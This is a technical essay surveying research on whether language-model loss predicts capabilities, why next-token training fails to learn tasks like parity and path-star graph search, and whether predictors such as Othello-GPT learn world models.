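Two models can have the same average loss even if only one has the one-in-a-million skill. The model without it could make up the difference by saving 0.1002 bits instead of 0.1 on each use of the comma habit. Average loss would be enough to identify what a model could do if every model learned the same units in the same order, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that.

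A model's loss can closely track its test performance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached that loss through larger size or through training on more text.

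On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems). On these, the models did no better than chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats per token, and then improved. Schaeffer and colleagues had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the jumps remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability each model gave to the correct answer.

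One proposal is to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. The results don't show that a model must be able to pass exams to reach a loss of 2.2. That figure is specific to one body of text and one tokenization. All the models learned from the same mixture, probably in much the same order, so their loss indicated how far along that order each one was.

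*LLMs on the Line* (2025) supports this reading, since it finds that pretraining data most influences how training loss translates into loss on test tasks. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues infer from it that models trained on the same data to equal loss have equal capabilities, even when their architectures and tokens differ. They call this rule the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it in their own work.

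Exceptions occur even when the data is held fixed. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from artificial grammars, which let them calculate the entropy floor exactly. Their models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recover features of the grammar from each model's internal activations.

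For one grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. A normally trained model reached 3.204, and the classifier was right 49.2% of the time on one of the tasks. A second model of the same size, trained with an extra objective meant to spoil the classifier's results, reached a loss of 3.206 and an accuracy of 42.3%. A lookup table containing the exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss but also the worst accuracy, 39.7%. Larger models also had higher accuracy than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after loss had stopped falling.

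Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. Among solutions with equal loss, ordinary training drifts towards those where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and further training produced better results from these solutions. This explanation may well be right for their models, but it may not extend to others. Their models were so close to the minimum possible loss that they all gave almost the same probabilities and differed only in how well they performed after further training. Language models trained on real text are still far from that minimum.

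But something similar does happen in ordinary language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero, during pretraining and then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples). Models with similar pretraining loss sometimes scored differently on reasoning tests after fine-tuning. Models with lower loss usually scored better, but in three of the five groups of models, some scored worse.

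### Practice for the test

A low score can also come from an unfamiliar test format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers suspected that the newer models had seen more material resembling the tests, since some developers had begun to put questions and instructions into the pretraining data. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test.

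Changing the question format had a similar effect. In the usual form of MMLU, the model picks one of four lettered options. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model gave each answer as a continuation of the question, the newer models' advantage nearly disappeared. On two other tests, where this second method is standard, the newer models had hardly any advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, which produced a gap of 11 or 12 points. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

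This weakens the case for a fixed threshold. The older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰, some 20 times less. This practice is tiny compared with pretraining, so models that had scored at chance probably already had much of what the exam tests. The GSM8K case is less clear, because 600,000 worked problems may teach some mathematics as well as the format.

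### Predicting test scores from loss

Developers want to know a large model's abilities before they pay to train it. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found simple curves that link a model's training loss to its loss on the text of test tasks. Test scores have been harder to predict. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a law for the average score over many tasks and left individual tasks to future work.

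In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the 46 tasks in that study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one question-answering test, models trained on one collection of text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

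Some of this irregularity comes from the measurements. Lourie and colleagues point out that one test showed no trend among models with similar losses but showed one over a wider range. Even so, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tests still varies considerably from one saved version of a model to the next, especially in small models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of every size and training strategy fell on a single curve, but the researchers were plotting the average of five tests against loss. Averaging hides the variation that matters to someone studying one capacity. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found a similar problem in models of chemical formulas. Their loss fell steadily with scale, but the benefit varied greatly by task, so the paper suggests testing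 candidate models on a small sample of the task itself.

The most detailed figures on prediction error come from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and compared two methods. The first predicts a model's loss on the correct answers from the amount of computation, and then predicts accuracy from that loss. The second skips the loss and fits accuracy Q directly to computation C:

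−log Q = A / C^α

Here A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On larger, held-out models, the two versions of the first method had average errors of 6.4% and 6.7% of the true score, compared with 2.0% for the direct formula. Accuracy followed loss closely, so the researchers attribute the first method's larger errors to compounding, in which a small error in predicted loss becomes a larger error in predicted accuracy. In a separate tally of all 12 tests, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, ranging from under 1% on a set of science questions to 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on a programming test.

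These predictions are good for models with up to about seven times the computation of those used for the fit, but much less useful for a capacity that has yet to appear. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, and they warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only past a threshold that differs from test to test. The choice of training data also limits the predictions. When the researchers trained models on general web text alone, scores on general questions still rose predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

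### What a fall in loss reveals

A drop of 0.01 bits in a model's average loss could come from learning five habits like the one about commas, or 2,500 skills like the one-in-a-million skill. If earlier models had similar data and training, researchers may be able to tell from their records which abilities usually come with a loss that low. Without such records, they cannot tell from the average loss whether the model has learned to multiply.

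A model could completely acquire the one-in-a-million skill without visibly changing the average loss curve, because the skill affects only about ten tokens in a test set of 10 million. Measuring the loss on just the tokens that need the skill makes the 4-bit improvement easy to see. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work from 2026 that measured the loss separately for different groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

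Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capacity by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Such a forecast would cover a single skill, unlike forecasts based on how long a model's text stays indistinguishable from human text. One can imagine counting the tokens that multiplication would help to predict, but it is much harder to say how many tokens depend on working out what a writer is hiding.

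Developers can also change how often a skill is useful by changing the training mixture. Krajewski and colleagues drew 10% of the tokens in their main mixture from a collection of mathematical reasoning, far more than a random sample of the web would contain. If a new mixture makes a skill useful 100 times as often, the gain from that skill is 100 times as large. For the one-in-a-million skill, the gain would be 0.0004 bits, still only a fifth of the gain from the comma habit.

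## When does training fail to find a capacity the task requires?

Training can fail to find a skill that is very common in the training text, as Bai and colleagues showed in their multiplication experiments.

Training can fail for three reasons. The architecture may be unable to compute the solution. It may be able to, but gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights, doesn't find the solution in any feasible time. Or the model may learn an easier rule that predicts most of the text, leaving too little loss for it to learn the rest. All three produce wrong answers, but the remedies differ. Adding layers, for instance, won't help if the model already had enough.

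### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input adds parallel calculations but no sequential steps. Complexity theorists describe the resulting limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of gates that each output 1 when the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. The number of gates may grow with the input length n as n² or n³, but not as 2ⁿ, and the length of the longest chain of gates must not grow with n.

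According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) strengthens the case by allowing the transformer far more numerical precision than anyone could use in practice.

Suppose the input is a list of roads between towns, and the question is whether one can drive from A to B. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot answer this in one pass for maps of every size. The result depends on the standard but unproven assumption that the problem lies outside TC⁰. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) reaches similar conclusions about arithmetic expressions and systems of equations. For any fixed number of layers, the transformer fails at some problem size, even if its width grows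 polynomially with that size.

These theorems are about what happens as problems grow, so they do not rule out a model that handles every map of six towns. They also do not explain models' trouble with multiplication, because multiplying two whole numbers is a TC⁰ problem, though a particular model may still have too few layers for it.

Chain of thought relaxes the limit, because each written token gives the model another pass through its layers. For the road map, the model can write down the towns it can reach from A, then the towns it can reach from those, until B appears or the list stops growing. The survey reports that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length. If it grows only logarithmically, which might mean about ten steps for 1,000 tokens, the transformer stays inside TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to the input length, idealised transformers can compute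 anything that takes linear time, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time. With polynomially many steps, they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, and with no limit on steps they can run any program. However, no practical number of steps would recover the phrase behind a cryptographic hash.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) suggests that many sequential reasoning problems may need a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Like the other theorems, its results show only that some setting of the weights would solve the problem, not whether training would find that setting.

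### Parity gives no credit for partial progress

The standard example of a rule that a network can express but struggles to learn is parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. With three bits there are eight cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
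| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the four rows where x₁ is 0, the parity is 0 twice and 1 twice. The same is true where x₁ is 1, and for each value of the other two bits. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, the parity can still be either value, depending on x₃, and the same holds for any two bits, whatever their values. A predictor that correctly combines only two of the bits therefore has a loss of 1 bit per answer, the same as one that guesses. With 50 bits, correctly combining 49 of them does not lower the loss. In multiplication, by contrast, a model can lower its loss by learning to compute the last digit before it can compute the middle ones.

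A shallow transformer can compute parity, so the model's size does not explain why training fails. As *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* notes, the transformer can average the bits to find how many are 1s and then check whether that number is odd.

In a common version of the task, the answer is the parity of some fixed but unknown subset of the bits. For 50 bits there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about 10¹⁵, and any two of them give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that is wrong about one bit of the subset therefore scores no better than a guess that is wrong about most of them, so gradient descent gets almost no information about which way to move. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) cites proofs that a family of methods that includes variants of gradient descent needs on the order of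 2ⁿ steps for n bits. The data does contain enough information to find the subset, because someone who treated each example as a linear equation could normally solve for it with about 60 examples.

### Learning from written-out steps

Now suppose the training text also gives the running parity after each bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last entry is the answer. Each entry depends on only two tokens, the previous entry and the next bit. The model copies the previous entry if the bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. With 50 bits, a model that has to find which two tokens matter has fewer than 5,000 pairs to choose from, instead of 10¹⁵ subsets. Each step also has its own token and its own loss, so learning one step reduces the loss even while the model still gets others wrong.

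Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that any gradient-based method of limited precision needs many updates to teach a one-layer transformer parity if training omits the intermediate parities. A single update is enough when training includes them and uses teacher forcing to supply the true earlier steps.

Malach's theorem is far more general. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor, one of the simplest kinds, learns to approximate that function. A linear predictor cannot compute the parity of two bits in a single step, but its choice of the most probable token acts like a threshold gate. Since the predictor feeds each chosen token back in as input, a long enough chain of tokens can imitate a circuit, with one gate per token.

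The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The training sequences must contain the intermediate results of the computation, and some predictor of the chosen kind must be able to predict every token in them correctly. Malach stresses that learning is still difficult, because somebody has to supply these steps. He measures this difficulty by the number of intermediate tokens needed, which he calls length complexity.

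Writing fewer tokens can make a task harder to learn. To find the parity of 64 bits by combining them in pairs, a model writes 63 results, and each of the first 32 requires choosing the right pair out of 2,016. If it combines them eight at a time, it writes only nine results, but each of the first eight requires choosing the right set out of about 4.4 billion. Malach shows that, for linear predictors, a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the number of bits is enough, whereas earlier work had needed a number proportional to the number of bits.

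His experiments used four-digit multiplication with every step of the school method written out. A network without attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different tokens, got every digit right on 96.9% of new problems. GPT-3.5, which had not had this training, got 1.2% of the same problems right. So the written steps can matter more than the architecture. The architecture still made a difference, since a small transformer trained on the same data got only 72% of individual digits right.

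Malach concludes that if some program could achieve general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data. This is correct, but the data would have to record the program's intermediate computations. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect next-token training to produce capacities whose workings nobody has written down.

### When only some examples show the steps

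Ordinary text only sometimes includes the steps that lead to an answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* reproduces this with a mixture of long and short parity examples. Each example begins with random bits, say 50 of them. With probability p, the example is long and continues with the running parities, the last of which is the answer; otherwise it is short and continues with only the answer.

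The transformers soon learned to write long answers correctly, but their short answers remained guesses. Because minimising the loss requires matching the proportions in the data, they also produced long answers with probability p. Sampled answers were therefore right with probability p + (1 − p)/2, which is 62.5% for p = 0.25.

When the program always chose the most probable token instead, accuracy stayed at 50% unless p was above about 1/3, even after nearly 13 million training sequences. The first two tokens explain this threshold. A long answer starts with the first input bit. A short answer is just the parity, which the model cannot predict and which equals the first bit half the time. The first bit is therefore always the more probable first token. The probability that an answer starts with this bit and continues is p, and the probability that it starts with this bit and stops is (1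 − p)/2. If p is below 1/3, stopping is more probable, so the model gives the first bit as its whole answer.

Next-token training did eventually succeed with 11 or 12 bits, and the researchers attribute the failure at 50 bits to too few examples rather than too small a model. Next-token training alone failed to teach the model to give the parity immediately. The model could already work out the parity step by step, but it never did so when it always chose the most probable next token.

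RL changes the proportions. Long answers are almost always right and short ones are right only half the time, so rewarding correct answers favours the long ones. In the simplest version, the model trains on its own correct answers, and the share of long answers rises in each round from p to

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

Each round of RL doubles the odds of a long answer. If the share of long answers, p, starts at 0.25, one round raises it to 0.4, which is above the threshold. If p starts at 0.05, it takes four rounds to pass the threshold. In the experiments with p = 0.25, RL on a handful of sequences raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50.

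*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* proves that a simplified model built from linear predictors learns parity efficiently through next-token training followed by RL, provided that long examples are not exponentially rare. The result holds if their share shrinks as 1/d², where d is the number of bits, but not if it halves with every extra bit, because the model would then almost never be trained on one.

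RL also cannot amplify a method that the model has not yet learned. When RL began too early, answers grew longer but did not always become correct. In a harder test, with seven-digit multiplication and working shown in 10% of the examples, the model failed to learn the written method in any of three runs, and RL could not help. The approach assumes that the training text already contains correct demonstrations, which is plausible for school arithmetic but less so for reasoning that people rarely write down.

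### The path-star task

In the parity data, the useful steps come before the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which the text also contains every step, but in an order that lets the model avoid learning from them.

The task uses a graph in which several arms lead out from a start node. The model reads a shuffled list of the links, then the start and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. It has to write the path between them. Suppose the links are 5→1, 3→9, 7→3, 1→8, 7→5 and 9→4, the start is 7 and the goal is 8. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Someone standing at 7 can go to 3 or 5, and must look further ahead to choose between them. Working backwards from 8 is easier, because the only link into 8 comes from 1, and the only link into 1 comes from 5.

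With teacher forcing, the model can predict most of the path without working backwards. When it predicts the node after 5, it has already seen the 5, so it only has to find the link that starts with 5 and copy the other end. The same lookup gives the node after 1, and it works on every arm, even those that don't lead to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

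Once the model has learned the lookup, its loss on the later nodes is almost zero, so training on them no longer helps it learn the route back from the goal. Only the choice between 3 and 5 remains to be learned. To choose reliably, the model has to chain several backward lookups, and a mistake in any of them leads to an arbitrary node. A partly correct method therefore doesn't reduce the loss, much as with parity.

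If there are c candidate operations for each of l steps, a search by trial and error has to cover about cˡ combinations. With ten candidates per step, there are 10,000 combinations for four steps and 10²⁰ for 20 steps. This estimate assumes that the learner chooses each step separately. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that every step in their task is the same operation, so a model inclined to repeat one operation would have only c options to try.

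Two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, were trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape at a time, then tested on new graphs of the same shape. With two arms, all three models found the right path about 49% of the time. With five arms the rate was 19% to 20%, and with ten arms it was 8% to 10%. Picking an arm at random and following it to the end would give roughly the same scores. One of the transformers, GPT-2 large, had been pretrained on ordinary text, but this made no difference.

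Two further tests support their explanation. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it missed the goal. GPT-2 large trained to predict only the first node still scored 50% with two arms and 19% with five. The first node is therefore hard to learn even without the lookup. Predicting the rest of the answer could have taught the model how to find that node, but the lookup lets it predict the later nodes without learning this. The failure also differs from the accumulation of errors during generation, because the model goes wrong at the first choice.

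Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. In one, they replaced the true path in the model's input with meaningless placeholders, so that it had to predict every node from the graph alone. They call this teacherless training. In the other, they kept teacher forcing but wrote the path backwards, starting from the goal. The results for GPT-2 large, in per cent of paths entirely right, were:

| Arms | Nodes per arm, with start | Standard training | Teacherless | Path reversed |
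|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

The results on reversed paths show that the network can express the backward method and learn it by next-token prediction. As with primes and their product, how hard the prediction is depends on the order of the text. With teacherless training, the pretrained model solved the smaller graphs even though the paths weren't reversed. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it found the backward method by itself. It failed on the larger graphs, and the two models without pretraining failed on nearly all the graphs. With no shortcut available, those two usually couldn't fit the training data.

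### Predicting several tokens at once

A milder remedy, multi-token prediction, keeps the true path in the input but trains the model to predict several future tokens at each position. Developers have used it in large models such as DeepSeek-V3. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples. After training, the model still generated one token at a time.

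The paper explains the gain with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer and a path of three nodes: start, middle and goal. At the start node, the extra token to predict is the goal, which the prompt names, so the first layer learns to pick it out. The second layer then needs only one lookup to find the middle node, which comes just before the goal. Under next-token training, the learning signals for the two layers are entangled. The extra prediction separates them and rewards the model for picking out the goal, even before it can find the middle node.

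Multi-token prediction also helps when the shortcut is unavailable. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every node, so looking up the next link never settles the choice. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn this task, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On logic puzzles that require finding values for several variables that satisfy a formula, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On a number game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

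Other researchers have tried alternatives to standard next-token training. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model run several steps on its own internal states before choosing a token, and trained those steps against the true tokens that follow. This beat standard training on mazes and Sudoku. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state, and reports nearly 100% accuracy on every path-star graph it tested. It also reports that multi-token objectives made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse.

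### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same thing happens with stories. In their example, a hero's friend suddenly turns against him and later turns out to be a double agent. An author has to plan the secret before writing the betrayal. During training, a model is given the betrayal and the confession as input, so it can easily predict the explanation that follows and may never learn that the explanation shaped the earlier events. They conjectured that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then make up explanations for them, but they did not test this.

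Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls their wider claims about next-token prediction unfounded, or at least extremely limited. He confirmed that small transformers fail on the standard task, even with only nine nodes in the graph and a constant supply of new examples, but he showed that minor changes make it learnable. One was to hide or replace some of the earlier path nodes during training. If the 5 is hidden when the model has to predict the 1, the model can't look up the link from the 5, but it can step back from the goal, 8. That single step is part of the longer search that finds the 5. Another was to list each arm's links in order, though still mixed with those of other arms. The models then learned the task even though the shortcut was still available.

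Frydenlund concludes that the underlying problem is the lack of smaller subtasks to learn from. His experiments show that standard methods can learn the task, but all his fixes worked less well as the graphs grew. He also reports that other researchers have rewritten parity as a path-star problem in which the model predicts only the first node, so predicting that node must be at least as hard as parity.

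*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps back models could learn to look when trained only on the first node, at one fixed path length. It counted any accuracy clearly above chance as success. A small transformer managed three steps but failed at four, the shortest distance in Bachmann and Nagarajan's tests. Adding layers did not help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with its hidden reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in the prompt.

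Models trained on paths of six, seven or eight steps never beat chance, yet models trained on five steps could then solve paths of up to eight. The models could therefore carry out the longer search but could not learn it from long paths alone. When Xu and colleagues let a model write out the backward search, it learned to handle 20 steps after 20 training updates. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass, because the training data included short problems alongside long ones.

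Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, and it often includes partial solutions. Bachmann and Nagarajan wrote that it was unclear whether the failure carries over to everyday text generation. In a later *FAQ*, Nagarajan says that the striking failure requires arms that never branch, and that language isn't structured this way. He expects a model trained on a mixture of path lengths to solve the task, and agrees that chain of thought or RL could help. He still argues that next-token training can waste data and computation by failing to use supervision that the text already contains, even if the model eventually recovers from the shortcut.

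## Do good predictors learn what produced the data, or shortcuts?

On the path-star task the shortcut was easy to detect, because models that relied on it picked an arm at random. But when a model predicts almost perfectly, we can't tell from its score how it does so. It might predict moves in a board game by keeping track of the pieces, or by applying many small rules that happen to work on the games it has seen. Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal representation of the states and rules that produced the data.

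Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes its use for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. In research on board games, it usually means a record of the current state, such as which squares are occupied. In research on agents, it means a way to predict how the state will change after an action. A system can keep an accurate record of the state without having learned any general law about how it changes.

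### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that predictors learn such records comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves does not include.

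In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Each token named one of the 60 squares where players can place discs, and the model received no information that the squares form a grid. In new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another model on the rest, which had an error rate of 0.02%.

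They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a probe, a small classifier. It takes the network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. They trained the probe on positions where they knew the board and tested it on others. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. A probe with one extra layer of its own misclassified 1.7% at the best layer.

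An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the board. But a powerful probe might be computing the board from traces of the moves. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also carry traces of the moves. That probe got about 26% of squares wrong, so training the network had made the board much easier to recover from its activations.

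Even a perfect probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads, so Li and colleagues tested this by intervening. They changed the network's activations until the probe read one square differently, for example black instead of white, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses this representation to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. They counted each illegal move among the top predictions and each legal move missing from them as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 against the edited board. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The training data contained no such boards, so memorised pairs of positions and moves cannot easily explain this result.

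*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probe had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the label of every disc changes each turn. A linear probe trained on these labels was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for one trained on colours. A disc's colour depends on both who owns it and whose turn it is. It is the parity of those two bits, which a linear rule cannot compute. A probe can therefore fail even when the network represents the state, if the researcher trains it on the wrong labels.

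These simpler labels also made the network easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one fixed vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc with another vector left an average of 0.02 errors.

However, the board does not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from around the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the whole board, and that this happened more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough, such as one based only on the discs around each empty square. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues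 suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job. If so, it could have learned both the board and shortcuts.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that a method needing no labelled examples recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and that different models learned very similar features. The result therefore does not depend on one network. It may still depend on Othello, because the board affects almost every token and the training data contains only Othello games. Tracking the board reduces Othello-GPT's loss far more than learning multiplication reduces the loss of a model trained on web text.

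### Beliefs about a hidden process

Most text leaves some uncertainty about what produced it, unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the board exactly. An ideal predictor of such text must assign a probability to each state the source might be in and update these probabilities with every token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers do this.

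One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of three steps: it writes 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the source is in the cycle gives each step a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, it is twice as likely to have come from the step that always writes 1 as from the random step. The observer should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that the random bit comes next and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is 0, the observer should consider the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to follow.

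At that point the observer gives the next token a 50% chance of being 0, just as at the start. But the observer's beliefs about later tokens differ. After "1, 0", one more token reveals where the source is in its cycle, whereas at the start one token is not enough. A system that only had to predict the next token could treat the two situations as the same.

Shai and colleagues first used a source with three hidden states and three tokens. In theory, the beliefs an observer can reach about the hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. The researchers trained a transformer on text from the source, then used linear regression to map the 64 activations at its last layer to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared and became sharper as training went on. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested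 it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the pattern.

A second source generates two random bits followed by their parity. It has five hidden states, and an observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about them, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The transformer's last layer did not contain these beliefs, but all its layers together did. Distances between the transformer's representations of different beliefs correlated strongly with the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but only weakly with the distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information that mattered only for predicting tokens after the next one.

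The same theory gives a precise version of the claim that predicting is harder than writing. The source is always in one of five states, but the predictor has to distinguish 36 possible beliefs about which state that is. These sources are tiny, however, and training can cover every belief many times. The results make it plausible that a language model tracks a few likely explanations of a text, but not that it tracks everything in the world that affects the next word.

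### What a competent agent must contain

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with certain abilities must contain a model anyway. The agent receives a goal and a history of states and actions, and picks the next action. The proof makes four assumptions:

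- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change.
- Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- For every goal with at most n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

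Here a world model is an estimate of each probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out such an estimate, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and the agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible chance, the error is at most about 0.075. Making the goals 100 times longer cuts this maximum error to about 0.0075. If P is only 0.001, the maximum error for n = 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

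The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp 30% of the time. The agent can either press a red button and then try for at most k lights in 100 pulls, or press a blue button and try for more than k. For k = 29 the blue button is better, because the chance of more than 29 lights is about 54%, but for k = 30 the red button is better, because the chance of at most 30 is about 55%. A perfect agent therefore switches from blue to red at k = 30, and an observer can infer from its choices alone that the lamp lights about 30% of the time.

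Richens and colleagues tried this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state and, when δ is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random.

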